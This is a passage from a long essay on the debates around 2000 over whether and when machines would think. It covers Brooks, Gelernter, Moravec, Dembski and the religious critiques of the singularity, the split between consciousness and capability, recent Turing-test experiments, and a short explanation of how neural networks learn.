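- **Computers were too slow.** Deep Blue used much the same ideas as a chess program from the 1960s, but was so much faster that Kasparov felt it was playing with a plan.
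- **Everyone was missing something.** People who left mass out of a simulation would get falling objects right and notice the mistake only when the objects collided.

Brooks was most interested in the missing idea. It could be some unknown ingredient of living matter, as Penrose had suggested, but he seemed to prefer a new piece of mathematics. He imagined scientists who had never heard of computation finding a working computer. They could measure its signals for years without understanding it, yet a good nineteenth-century mathematician could have learned the necessary idea in a few days. In *Beyond Computation* (Brooks, 2002), he insisted that he was not talking about anything outside biology or chemistry.

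Like McCarthy's view that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs, this is an objection to the timetable and not to the possibility of intelligent machines. Brooks called the arrival of the missing idea "totally unforeseeable". He was less cautious elsewhere. According to Counterbalance, his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines* expected robots with emotions, desires, love and pride by about 2020. His argument in *Nature* also has a weakness, which is that a missing idea explains any failure equally well. He dismissed the simplest explanations because nobody had yet succeeded with them, but few people could afford to try very large models in 2001. (Networks with many more layers, and far more computing power, later transformed computer vision.)

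### Does thinking require emotion?

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, thought that most AI research had left out half of the mind. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), he told a conference at Carnegie Mellon in October 2000 that a computer would never think until it could imitate the whole range of mental life, including emotion, dreams, hallucinations and the sensation of touch.

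His 1994 book *The Muse in the Machine* explains why. People reason step by step when they concentrate, but as they relax, their memories begin to run together, and eventually they fall asleep and dream. Gelernter thought that emotion links memories that have nothing else in common. A sad afternoon may remind someone of a piece of music because both produced the same feeling. He believed that original analogies come from such links, so a computer without feelings would never make them.

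The neurologist Antonio Damasio had found evidence that emotion matters even in ordinary decisions. One of his patients had brain damage that blunted his emotions but left his reasoning intact. When Damasio offered two dates for the next appointment, the patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each. He could think of relevant facts but could not stop, so emotion may be part of how people solve the problem of relevance.

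This is good evidence that an intelligent machine needs something to do the job of emotion. But a program might do that job by attaching numbers to memories and options, much as Moravec's robots would learn from reward and punishment. Gelernter could answer that such a robot would feel nothing, but that objection is about consciousness and does not show that the robot would make worse decisions or duller analogies.

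Gelernter also denied that the mind is to the brain as software is to a computer, because nobody can run one person's mind on another person's brain. But a program written for one kind of computer won't run on another kind either, unless somebody writes software that imitates the original machine, which is what brain emulation proposes to do for the brain.

### The forecasters' answers

Moravec agreed with the skeptics about which abilities were hardest for machines. In 1988 he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Others named this Moravec's paradox. He argued that this was because evolution had been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly.

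Moravec put the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, but the brain uses that power very inefficiently for arithmetic. A person takes about a second to add two digits, so a 1-MIPS computer is up to a million times faster at sums with a hundred-millionth of the power. Computers have no such advantage in vision, which the brain already does efficiently. Moravec compared rising computer power to a flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess, and would cover hand-eye coordination and social skill last.

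This accounts for the pattern of success and failure better than anything Dreyfus offered, but it does not prove that computing power was the main thing missing. At Stanford, Moravec said that a 1,000-MIPS computer was about equal to a guppy. Such computers existed by then, but no robot could look after itself as well as a guppy can. At the Carnegie Mellon conference, he described Xavier, a 1990s robot that could get stuck under a potted plant's hanging leaf. Moravec could reply that programmers had only just got the hardware and needed time to use it.

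The simulations in which his later robots would rehearse their actions also gave him an answer to Dreyfus about common sense. A robot that simulates carrying a tray too fast can see the tea spill without having a rule about tea. The robots would correct the simulations whenever reality turned out differently. The simulations would also include what objects are for and how people feel about things. That part is much harder, because a robot cannot measure why a gift has offended someone as easily as it can measure how a cup falls.

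Like Dreyfus, Kurzweil had little faith in hand-coded knowledge. By the 1990s, speech recognition programs that learned statistical patterns from recordings had beaten programs based on linguists' rules. Kurzweil expected the same self-organizing methods, combined with designs taken from the brain, to work for the rest of intelligence. Dreyfus could answer that speech programs have correct transcripts to learn from, but most situations in life don't come with a correct answer.

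They differed most over scale. Dreyfus accepted that the brain might solve the problem of relevance by collecting statistics in its hundreds of trillions of connections, but thought this was far beyond any foreseeable computer. Storing one byte for each of 200 trillion connections takes 200,000 gigabytes. Disks cost about $10 per gigabyte in 2000, so the storage alone would have cost $2 million, and the price was falling fast. Computers still could not use that much information quickly, but Dreyfus had little reason to call a computer that could unforeseeable.

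A machine would also need something to fill that memory with. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would have read everything people had written. Lenat had spent his career on the assumption that a machine can't learn common sense by reading unless it already has a good deal of it, and Dreyfus thought that it would need a body and a culture as well. Nobody in 2000 could test this, because no program could learn from text on anything like that scale. (Language models later did.)

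## Religious critics and the charge that the singularity is itself a religion

Dreyfus thought a machine would need a body and a culture before it could have common sense. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher with a divinity degree, thought nothing made only of physical parts could have a mind at all. His objection was theological and concerned what people are. Other critics, many of them secular, criticized the forecasters and called belief in the singularity a religion in disguise. One can accept either criticism and reject the other.

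### Dembski's argument

Dembski made his case in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999), an essay in First Things for readers who mostly shared his dislike of materialism, the view that only physical things exist. He had some respect for older materialists such as Bertrand Russell, who accepted that death was the end, but he thought Kurzweil wanted the comforts of religion without God.

He first argued that a machine could have only an impoverished spirituality:

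1. A machine is a system of physical parts, and those parts and their interactions completely determine it.
2. Replacing a part with an identical one changes nothing, so an exact copy of a machine is the same machine.
3. A machine's past is therefore irrelevant to what it is now.
4. Virtue and sin depend on what someone has done, so they cannot belong to a machine.
5. If God acted on a machine and changed its state, its parts would no longer completely determine it, so it would no longer be a machine.
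6. Any sense of God's presence that a machine has must therefore come from the machine itself.

Dembski imagined an axe murderer whose brain accidentally enters the same state as Mother Teresa's just before he dies. If the murderer is a machine, he is now in good repair and has nothing to repent. Dembski wrote that in the Christian tradition, people become holy through a long effort that also requires God's help.

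Dembski applied the argument to some Christians too. Nancey Murphy, a theologian at Fuller Seminary, believed that people are wholly physical and that God will one day resurrect them. Dembski thought her view made people machines just as much as Kurzweil's did.

Step 5 depends on the definition. It shows only that a computer would no longer count as a "machine" if God acted on it, not that God could not act on it. Someone who believes that God can part a sea should also accept that God can change a number in a computer's memory. Turing had made a similar point in 1950 about the claim that only people have souls. He thought the claim limited God's power, since God could presumably give a machine a soul.

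Dembski also argued that people are not machines. He cited the neurologist John Lorber's account of a mathematics student with an IQ of 126 whose scan showed a layer of brain tissue only about a millimetre thick, where 45 millimetres is normal. The case is weak evidence that minds do not depend on brains, because the student still had a brain and fluid had probably compressed much of the tissue rather than destroyed it.

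He also used the frame problem. In his example, a man asks a bartender for a glass of water, the bartender points a gun at him, and the man says "thank you" and leaves. People can work out that the man had hiccups and that the fright cured them. Dembski saw no good reason to think that computers would ever manage this, and accused materialists of paying with promises. (Chatbots now explain the story easily, though it is an old riddle that they have probably read.)

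### The readers' complaint

In First Things' *Letters* (2000), Karl Stephan admired Dembski's essay but complained that it attacked a "straw machine". He wrote that engineers would not recognise a device with no history, because real machines have a history of use by people. John Futterman, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave the example of iron in a changing magnetic field. How strongly the iron is magnetised depends on earlier fields as well as the present one.

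Dembski replied that this was memory, not history. His example was a tree outside Auschwitz, which may be physically indistinguishable from other trees but has a very different history. He was right about the iron, which carries the effects of earlier fields in its present state. But the tree is an awkward example for him, because it has a history without needing any non-physical part. A materialist can say the same of a computer or a murderer, since what the murderer did remains true of him whatever state his brain is in now.

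Dembski granted Stephan that his own definition was an abstraction, but said he had taken it from the materialists. He himself believed that the world consists of whole things, each held together over time by a "substantial form", and that matter is only what remains when we ignore everything particular about them. He therefore did not regard a person as an assembly of parts.

Michael Kellman, a scientist at the University of Oregon, asked where the mind would come from if somebody built an embryo atom by atom and it grew into a conscious person. Dembski dismissed such thought experiments as fantastical, but he promised to retract his claims if anyone built a machine that "trounces our intellectual capacities". His definition of a machine would have allowed him to avoid retracting them by saying that any such device must be more than a machine.

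### The Discovery Institute and Kurzweil's reply

Dembski was a fellow of the Discovery Institute in Seattle, which published *Are We Spiritual Machines?* in 2002 with a shortened version of his essay. The institute is the leading promoter of intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. Biologists overwhelmingly reject it. The novelist Ken MacLeod (2008) described it as a new form of creationism, which the movement adopted after American courts ruled against teaching "creation science" in 1987, and which also lost in court in 2005. A strategy paper leaked from the institute in 1999 proposed to defeat scientific materialism and replace it with the belief that God created nature and human beings.

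This explains why the institute cared about Kurzweil. If evolution produced minds by purely physical means, engineers might too. But not every critic in the book shared its publisher's aims. Searle, Denton and Ray did not base their chapters on God. The publisher's motives also do not make Dembski's arguments wrong.

Kurzweil replied to Dembski in the book, arguing that people and things are defined by their patterns, which another material could carry. He also joked that he would like to know where to get some of Dembski's "intelligence-enhancing extra-material stuff" if it existed. Dembski answered in *The Primacy of the First Person* that Kurzweil already had it, because the stuff was the "I" that wanted some. He argued that patterns mean nothing until a person interprets them, and compared the brain to a book, since nobody learns anything from a book until they read it.

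The comparison doesn't explain how the reader understands anything, and Dembski treated intelligence as a basic fact that needs no explanation. The comparison also fits brain damage badly, because a torn page can spoil a story without making the reader indecisive, whereas the injury to Damasio's patient affected the person who was supposedly doing the reading.

Dembski raised a better objection to copying the brain. Even if every brain state corresponds to a computer state, he pointed out, every spoken word also corresponds to a written one, and that does not explain how people communicate. He was right that a list of matching states is not enough, as the replies to Searle's wall argument had also shown. But Kurzweil's computer would also have to share the brain's causal organization.

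The two men and Jay Richards, the book's editor, met in the ISCID chat of July 2002. Richards moved the discussion from consciousness to freedom. He argued that we experience our own free choices directly, and so should be more certain of them than of any theory that rules them out. Kurzweil agreed that his freedom was apparent to him, but said that nobody else could use it to distinguish him from an accurate simulation. He called his forecast that people would accept machines as conscious "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one". In Mind Matters (2019), Richards still held that people are both material and spiritual.

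Dembski named some tasks he had not seen evolutionary programs and neural networks do: solve the frame problem, understand language better than a three-year-old, and compose a Chopin prelude from scratch. David Cope's program EMI had already written mazurkas that fooled some trained musicians, but it did so by recombining parts of Chopin's own mazurkas. Dembski's examples make his position easier to test than Searle's. Still, he did not expect to be proved wrong, and a year later he told Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003) that Kurzweil's future was "a pipe dream".

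### Other theological responses

Ian Hutchinson, a Christian physicist at MIT, was less certain about the limits of machines. In *Essay Review*, Hutchinson (2000) accepted that computers might pass the Turing test and that people might come to see them as intelligent. But he objected to Kurzweil's confidence and called *The Age of Spiritual Machines* a work of popular apologetics for an "artificial intelligence faith".

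Kurzweil had retold the story of a servant who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Computers, he wrote, had gone through about 32 doublings and were entering the second half of the board, where things get interesting. Hutchinson thought the story taught the opposite lesson. If a grain weighs a fortieth of a gram, the two halves of the story look like this:

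first 32 squares: 2³² grains ≈ 4.3 billion ≈ 100 tonnes;

all 64 squares: 2⁶⁴ grains ≈ 18 billion billion ≈ 460 billion tonnes.

The second figure is several centuries of world harvests, so the emperor cannot keep his promise. Hutchinson was right that exponential growth has to stop, but the story does not show on which square it stops. Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 needed only 23 doublings from 1997, which would have left nine squares empty.

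Hutchinson also questioned Kurzweil's graph of computing since 1900. In the mid-twentieth century, engineers solved differential equations with analog computers, which represent numbers by quantities such as voltages. By his estimate, these gave about 100,000 times as much computing for the money as Kurzweil's curve showed for the period. They handled only one kind of problem, but Kurzweil could hardly exclude them for that reason, since he had used specialised neural chips to calculate when computers would match the brain. This makes the graph less convincing, at least for its early decades.

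Hutchinson ended by urging the church to study the subject, since theologians had hardly begun to consider what intelligent machines would mean. One of the few who had was Anne Foerst, a German theologian who worked at MIT alongside Brooks's team, which was building a humanoid robot called Cog. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, call her the first theologian to argue systematically that people would benefit religiously from relationships with intelligent machines. Foerst took the biblical statement that God made people in his image to mean that God has entered into a relationship with them, not that they have some special ability. On her reading, a robot that matched every human ability would not diminish people.

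Noreen Herzfeld, who taught both computer science and theology in Minnesota, also understood the image of God as relationship but drew a more cautious conclusion. She thought people wanted AI partly because they wanted someone to relate to, and that they should look to God and one another instead. In 2002 she contrasted "cybernetic immortality" with Christian resurrection. An uploaded person leaves the body behind and survives through human engineering for as long as the hardware lasts, whereas Christians hope that God will raise the whole person, body included. A Christian can therefore believe that engineers will build human-level AI and still object to the kind of eternal life that uploading offers.

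### "The Rapture for nerds"

A character in MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", the best-known joke about it. Many evangelical Protestants expect the Rapture, when Christ will lift believers off the Earth before the troubles of the last days. MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. His friend and fellow novelist Charles Stross recalled in The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012) that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere.

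The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* calls the phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic", which fits its tone but not the plot of MacLeod's novel. MacLeod's heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu, despises the people who uploaded themselves and believes they are mere programs. Sullivan (2005) points out in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* that the nerds turn out to be right, since they got their Rapture and are conscious. Ellen helps to destroy their descendants anyway. In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi (1999) could not decide whether she was humanity's saviour or its biggest mass murderer. MacLeod took her side, telling Locus in *Morality, Mortality, Mentality* (2000) that, like her, he thought people had no moral obligations to non-human beings.

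Believers had made similar jokes themselves. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, reported that Extropians used the word "technorapture" for the changes they expected by the 2030s. Outright accusations also predated the novel. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a December 1996 thread on the Extropians' mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young enthusiast, denied worshipping anything. He had only said that reviving frozen bodies was a job for greater minds than ours. An outline members had discussed a month earlier included the items "Singularity provides Interim Meaning of Life" and "History is about to end". One member doubted the first because nobody could know whether life afterwards would be more meaningful.

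Scholars and critics made the comparison more seriously. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers had pursued Christian hopes since the Middle Ages, especially the hope of recovering the perfection Adam lost. He included AI among his examples. Lanier called the totalists' expectations an "eschatology", a doctrine about the end of the world, and compared them to ideologies that treat history as predestined.

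Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, later developed the comparison in detail. He found four features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in Moravec and Kurzweil: a world divided in two (here mind and body, or software and hardware), unhappiness with the present (here slow learning and mortal bodies), a glorious new world, and people transformed so that they can live in it. The order of events is also similar. In the Book of Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world. In *Robot*, machines first support humanity in comfort, and then vast minds spread through space and convert everything into computation. Moravec's future also includes the dead, because these minds will occasionally replay human history in full detail.

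The singularity resembles a religion closely but not perfectly. Sullivan thought it was ultimately about "taking materialism seriously", since it treats brains and bodies as machines that people can understand and improve. Software also needs hardware to run on, so Kurzweil's division between the two is less deep than one between soul and body. Kurzweil's future includes no judgment of the dead, and Dembski objected to it because it had so little in common with Christianity.

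### What the resemblance is worth

A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still come true. Williams cited a 1980s poll in which 39 percent of Americans agreed that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture would follow. Their reasons were religious, but existing nuclear missiles made such a war possible.

The resemblance gives readers a reason to check for wishful thinking. One contributor to the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* that Hanson collected in 1998 warned about the long history of hopes for salvation, then said he believed in a coming singularity because the alternative was "too awful to accept". Wanting to avoid the alternative is not a reason to expect a singularity. Kelly suspected that wishful thinking also affects the predicted dates, and remarked that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029. But in 2012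 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared many AI forecasts with the forecasters' ages and did not find Kelly's pattern.

Wishes also affect some parts of a forecast more than others. Anyone can look up the price of a computer, so the hope of living forever can't distort that figure much. But that hope could easily influence someone's opinion on whether an uploaded copy is the same person, or how soon software will catch up with hardware.

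Kurzweil answered the charge in 2005. He admitted that his expectations somewhat resembled those of traditional religions, but said he had begun studying technology trends to time his inventions well, not to find a substitute for faith. This is believable, since an inventor who misjudges the price of memory loses money. Joy's reaction also weakens the charge, because he accepted much of the forecast and was horrified by it. Religions frighten people as well as comfort them, but the desire for immortality cannot explain why Joy was convinced.

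Hutchinson proposed a better test of faith than resemblance to religion. He predicted that AI enthusiasts would keep their convictions whether or not machines passed the Turing test on time, as they had after earlier disappointments. Scientists also revise their estimates, so revising a date is a sign of faith only when no failure would ever count against the belief. By that test, Dembski was less dogmatic than Hutchinson expected the enthusiasts to be, because he had said what would make him retract.

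In *dude you broke the future* (2018), Stross made the comparison more useful. He called transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, "a warmed-over Christian heresy", and recommended looking for every place in the story where "... and then a miracle happens". In the forecasts of 1999, the most likely place is the step from fast enough hardware to a program that thinks. Holland and Lanier had already criticised that step without needing to mention religion.

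## Were the two sides arguing about consciousness or capability?

Holland and Lanier mostly argued that even with fast hardware, engineers might never write a program that does everything people do. Searle mostly argued that such a program might still have no experiences. But critics and forecasters alike often treated an argument about capability as if it settled the question of consciousness, or the reverse.

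Searle stated the difference most clearly. In The New York Review of Books he granted Kurzweil, for the sake of argument, that computers "both can and will do everything he says they can and will do". He called such successes irrelevant to the questions about consciousness and cognition that concerned him. Kurzweil also forecast that people would believe machines' claims to be conscious. Searle would have no reason to withdraw his argument even if machines did everything Kurzweil expected and convinced nearly everybody that they had feelings.

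### Where each side slid

Searle did not always keep to his own distinction. He argued that nothing like Kasparov's thinking took place in Deep Blue, and concluded that the machine was "as irrelevant to human concerns" as a steel robot that no footballer could tackle. But the robot would matter a great deal to professional footballers if teams could field it. In his reply to Kurzweil's letter in The New York Review of Books, Searle listed Kurzweil's promises, including new bodies made of better materials and computers that convince us they are conscious, and said that all the arguments for them rested on "conceptual confusions". The Chinese room, however, has no bearing on whether engineers can build a more durable body.

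Kurzweil made the opposite mistake when he argued that anything able to converse convincingly must understand. In his reply to Lanier on Edge, he complained that Lanier simply assumed a computer could not be "as subtle" or "as conscious" as a brain, treating the two as a single assumption. He also repeated Brooks's remark that Lanier was "a closet Searlean". The label was unfair because Lanier's main objection was that nobody knew how to write the software, which would be a problem even if Searle was wrong.

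Dembski went from "no mind" to "will not happen". He gave Evangelicals Now a reason for calling Kurzweil's future a pipe dream: there was no evidence that "consciousness, intelligence, or conceptual understanding" had anything to do with computation. As an argument about what computers will do, this needs an extra premise:

1. Nothing that merely computes has a mind.
2. **Only something with a mind can do everything that people do.**
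3. Therefore no computer will do everything that people do.

Dembski did not defend the second step. In First Things he had also called it a "great mistake" to treat the mind-body problem as scientific, because he considered it a question about what exists. If he was right, it is hard to see how we could use the answer to predict which tasks a computer will be able to do in 2029.

One of Dembski's better arguments raises a reasonable doubt about capability, whatever one thinks about minds. In his reply to Kurzweil, he observed that Mozart and his contemporary Muzio Clementi could each, in principle, have written down any piece the other composed, yet Mozart was much the better composer. Similarly, a computer that can enter as many states as a brain may still lack a program that puts it in the right ones.

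Ari Schulman came closer to defending the missing premise in a later blog post for The New Atlantis. He questioned whether anyone could copy open-ended conversation without also copying consciousness. He expected machines to first take over the many things people can do by habit, with little awareness. Highly creative work and deep conversation would be among the last things machines took over, if they did so at all. He also thought the Chinese room was a weak defence of consciousness, because if a program can do everything a mind does without having experiences, it is unclear what experiences are for. Schulman's view connects the two questions, but if good conversation requires consciousness, then a machine that converses well is conscious, which is the conclusion Searle wanted to avoid.

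### Writers who kept the questions apart

In 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He added that the definition left open whether such an intellect was conscious. His earlier draft (Bostrom 1997) gives the same definition without this remark. He could add the remark without changing his calculations because they concern processing power and learning methods, not experience.

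Lanier treated consciousness as a moral question. He imagined that each person draws a "circle of empathy" around themselves, and that whatever is inside it deserves respect and rights. Many of his colleagues wanted to include computers one day. He did not, but he said that where to draw the circle was "ultimately a matter of faith". That is a slight overstatement, since people have included animals partly because of evidence about how they respond to pain. But appealing to faith let him state his moral position without pretending that it followed from the poor quality of software.

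*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) is the most careful treatment of this question. Chalmers argued that people will probably build AI at least as intelligent as themselves, that this will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that far more intelligent AI will follow. Searle and Ned Block had objected that a machine could behave exactly like us and still lack a mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by stipulating that, for his argument, "intelligence" means only how a system behaves and would behave. He wrote that the conclusion matters just as much in this sense, because such systems would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

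He discussed consciousness separately, in connection with uploading, where he argued that a system has a mind like ours if it duplicates the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs. His claims about intelligence don't depend on that view.

### Gelernter against Kurzweil at MIT

In 2006 Kurzweil debated David Gelernter at MIT, with Brooks as moderator. The transcript, *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), shows how easily the subject shifts between consciousness and capability, even when both speakers know the difference.

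Gelernter first objected on grounds of capability, repeating his old complaint that AI researchers were neglecting the less focused kinds of thought. But he saw no reason why software could not simulate them if researchers tried.

Gelernter had a separate objection about consciousness. A program is a set of instructions that can run on any computer, so a person can also carry them out by hand. Gelernter could imagine doing this with any program without a "new node of consciousness" appearing. He accepted that such a process might produce "powerful unconscious intelligence". Kurzweil answered that the program would be enormously complex and would run in parallel, like a brain. Gelernter replied that one slow processor can do anything a trillion parallel ones can, given enough time. That is correct about what they can compute, but it leaves open whether consciousness depends on how the computing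 is done.

Kurzweil had opened by distinguishing two senses of "conscious." An entity is *apparently* conscious if it behaves as though it has feelings, which he thought a machine must do to pass the Turing test. In the second sense, it is conscious if it really has subjective experiences. He said nobody could build a detector for these without making philosophical assumptions.

Kurzweil was less careful later. Gelernter had defined consciousness as private mental states, such as enjoying a memory, that need not have any visible effect. Kurzweil said that brain scanners were beginning to show these states, so they were "becoming an objective behavior". But researchers know which brain activity goes with a happy memory because people have told them what they were feeling. They can't calibrate a scanner this way for a machine unless they already trust the machine's reports.

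The dispute over Searle's simulated stomach came up again when Gelernter pointed out that nobody gets wet in a simulated rainstorm. Kurzweil answered that simulated creativity produces real ideas. This is a good answer about capability, but simulating experience may still not produce real experience.

When Brooks asked each man what would change his mind, neither gave a direct answer. Gelernter admitted he knew of no general test for consciousness. He assumed other people were conscious because they were creatures like himself, and he would credit even an unconscious man with a mind, though the man could not answer any questions. Kurzweil said he would accept an entity as conscious if it seemed to be, but called this a philosophical position, not a scientific one.

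### What depends on the answer

Machines can displace or endanger people without having any experiences. An employer can replace a translator with a program that has none, because the employer only needs the translations. According to Searle, the machine that beat Kasparov had no thoughts about chess, and a machine could defeat a general in the same way. Someone who fully agrees with Searle's review therefore has as much reason as Kurzweil to worry about machines displacing or endangering people.

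Uploading is different because its value to the customer depends on consciousness. Searle remarked that anyone seriously considering it ought to wonder whether the new hardware would be conscious. If it wasn't, the customer would die, even if the resulting program reported that the upload had succeeded. If Searle's doubts were correct, the uploaded majority that Kurzweil predicted for 2099 would be a disaster.

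People might still feel pressure to upload to keep up with capable machines. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thought that humans would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of other systems. But uploading is worthless to them if the copy feels nothing, and even a conscious copy may not be enough. Searle asked which copy would own his house or be married to his wife if he made a million copies of himself.

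Consciousness also matters to what people owe machines. Kurzweil told the MIT audience that our moral and legal systems rest on it because they are concerned with causing suffering to others, though some philosophers think that a being with goals of its own deserves consideration even if it feels nothing. People could make a million copies of a suffering program while wrongly denying that it suffers, or wrongly give rights to a million copies that feel nothing and let them outvote a city.

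### What a Turing test measures

Kurzweil expected the Turing test to play a large part in persuading people that machines were conscious. Programs have now passed versions of it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment in which judges chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The researchers had told some of the language models to play a particular kind of person. Judges chose as follows:

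| Program | How often judges chose it over the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, with minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, with minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with minimal instructions | 21% |

In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones said that with the right prompts the models could match people's "tone, directness, humor and fallibility". Such a prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, but it can hardly have given the model experiences it otherwise lacked. The score isn't a good measure of general ability either, since ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's statements into questions, did slightly better than GPT-4o.

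Turing's criterion was whether judges would go wrong as often with a machine as they did when a man pretended to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figures of five minutes and 70 percent came not from this criterion but from his forecast that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. The same paper describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and were right 68 percent of the time.

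Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, allowed much more time. They ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, and expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had learned from less Finnish than English. Each judge wrote questions, saw an answer from a person and one from the model, and gave a final verdict after at least three rounds. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, which gives an identification ratio of

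(17 − 16) ÷ 36 ≈ 0.03,

where 1 means that every judge was right and 0 is what guessing would produce. With so few judges, the margin of error is about 0.33 either way. The true ratio could be as high as 0.36, which is equivalent to being right about two times in three, so the experiment does not show that Finns are completely unable to tell the difference.

Judges who relied on slang and grammar did worse than chance because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Those who probed the known weaknesses of language models did better. Lanier had warned that a computer might pass the Turing test because people had become less intelligent, not because the computer had become more intelligent. He gave the example of people who borrow money they don't need so that credit-rating software will score them higher. Some of the Finnish judges went wrong for a different reason, which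 was that they looked for the wrong signs.

Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system to be human 37.8 percent of the time in English, compared with 86.7 percent for real people. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, from conversation to estimating colours. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and found that the gap between the systems and people was narrowing.

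All these experiments measure a capability, the ability to pass for a person. Skeptics had said in advance that passing would prove nothing about thought. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* argued that we accept other people as thinking beings on sight, before they say anything. But it also criticized AI because programmers "cannot pass his test". These positions are consistent if a thinking machine would have to pass but an unthinking one might pass too. The objection about failing the test no longer has force, but the objection that passing proves nothing about thought is as strong as before.

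Other capabilities are easier to test, because people can give a machine the work and compare its results with their own. They may disagree about which work counts. Kurzweil said at MIT that he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had argued for three months about the rules for their bet on the Turing test. They eventually agreed.

### Why nobody has an agreed test for consciousness

People normally attribute consciousness to others who resemble them in body, behaviour and origin. Language models closely resemble people in one kind of behaviour but hardly at all in other respects, so the usual evidence conflicts.

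Asking a machine whether it is conscious is not very informative. When an MIT audience member suggested this, Kurzweil pointed out that video game characters already say they are angry. Language models are also trained on many human descriptions of feelings, and their developers train them how to talk about themselves. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed keeping a machine from learning about consciousness, then seeing whether it develops the idea on its own. For a language model, this would mean removing most novels and every other mention of inner life from the training text.

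Another approach is to look inside the system. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. For example, one theory holds that information becomes conscious when a central "workspace" makes it available to all the specialised parts of the brain, so the researchers checked whether AI systems had anything similar. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Searle and Gelernter denied.

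Theories of consciousness remain in dispute. In 2025 a group that included supporters of two leading theories published experiments on 256 people, and some of the findings contradicted each theory. In 2026 writers on AI still disagreed about what to look for in a machine. *From Maps to Metabolism* requires processes grounded in metabolism, which no data centre has, while *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* requires a causal organization that a computer might have. A machine could therefore fail the first assessment and pass the second even if everyone understood correctly how it works.

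Gelernter compared the search for another way to produce consciousness to the search for artificial ultramarine, a blue pigment that painters once had to get from an expensive stone. French chemists made a substitute in the nineteenth century, but nobody could have known beforehand that they would succeed. The chemists had a great advantage over anyone trying to produce consciousness, because they could compare the two blues side by side.

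Better brain science might show which processes in people accompany consciousness. But every human subject has both the brain's computations and its chemistry, so it is hard to find out which of the two matters. Gradually replacing someone's neurons with perfect chips would keep the computations and remove the chemistry, but the patient would give the same reports whether or not they were still conscious.

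## Could learning from data replace theory, hand-written knowledge and a body?

Around 2000, skeptics named several tasks they did not expect computers to do soon. Whether a computer can do these tasks is much easier to check than whether it is conscious. Holland pointed to playing Go, Dreyfus to understanding sentences that make sense only to someone who knows everyday life, and Lanier to writing programs that write other programs. Computers can now do all of these, mostly by learning from data what nobody had managed to write down.

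### How a network learns from examples

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights. A training program gives the network an input, compares its output with the correct answer, and works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 1. The input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error has fallen to 5.76. After ten steps the weight is within about 0.01 of 3, although nobody told the program to multiply by 3.

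A large language model has billions of weights, which are trained to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Each next word serves as a correct answer, so every page supplies hundreds of them, which gets around the shortage of correct answers in everyday life. For example, training pushes the weights to favour "window" over "dog" after "She pressed her nose up against the". The programmer writes the procedure for adjusting the weights and never has to list which facts matter in which situations.

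A neural network doesn't slow down as it learns more, whereas Dreyfus expected programs that search a list of facts to do so. The network does about the same arithmetic to predict the next word whether it has learned from ten books or a million, though engineers usually build bigger networks when they have more text.

### Go without exhaustive search

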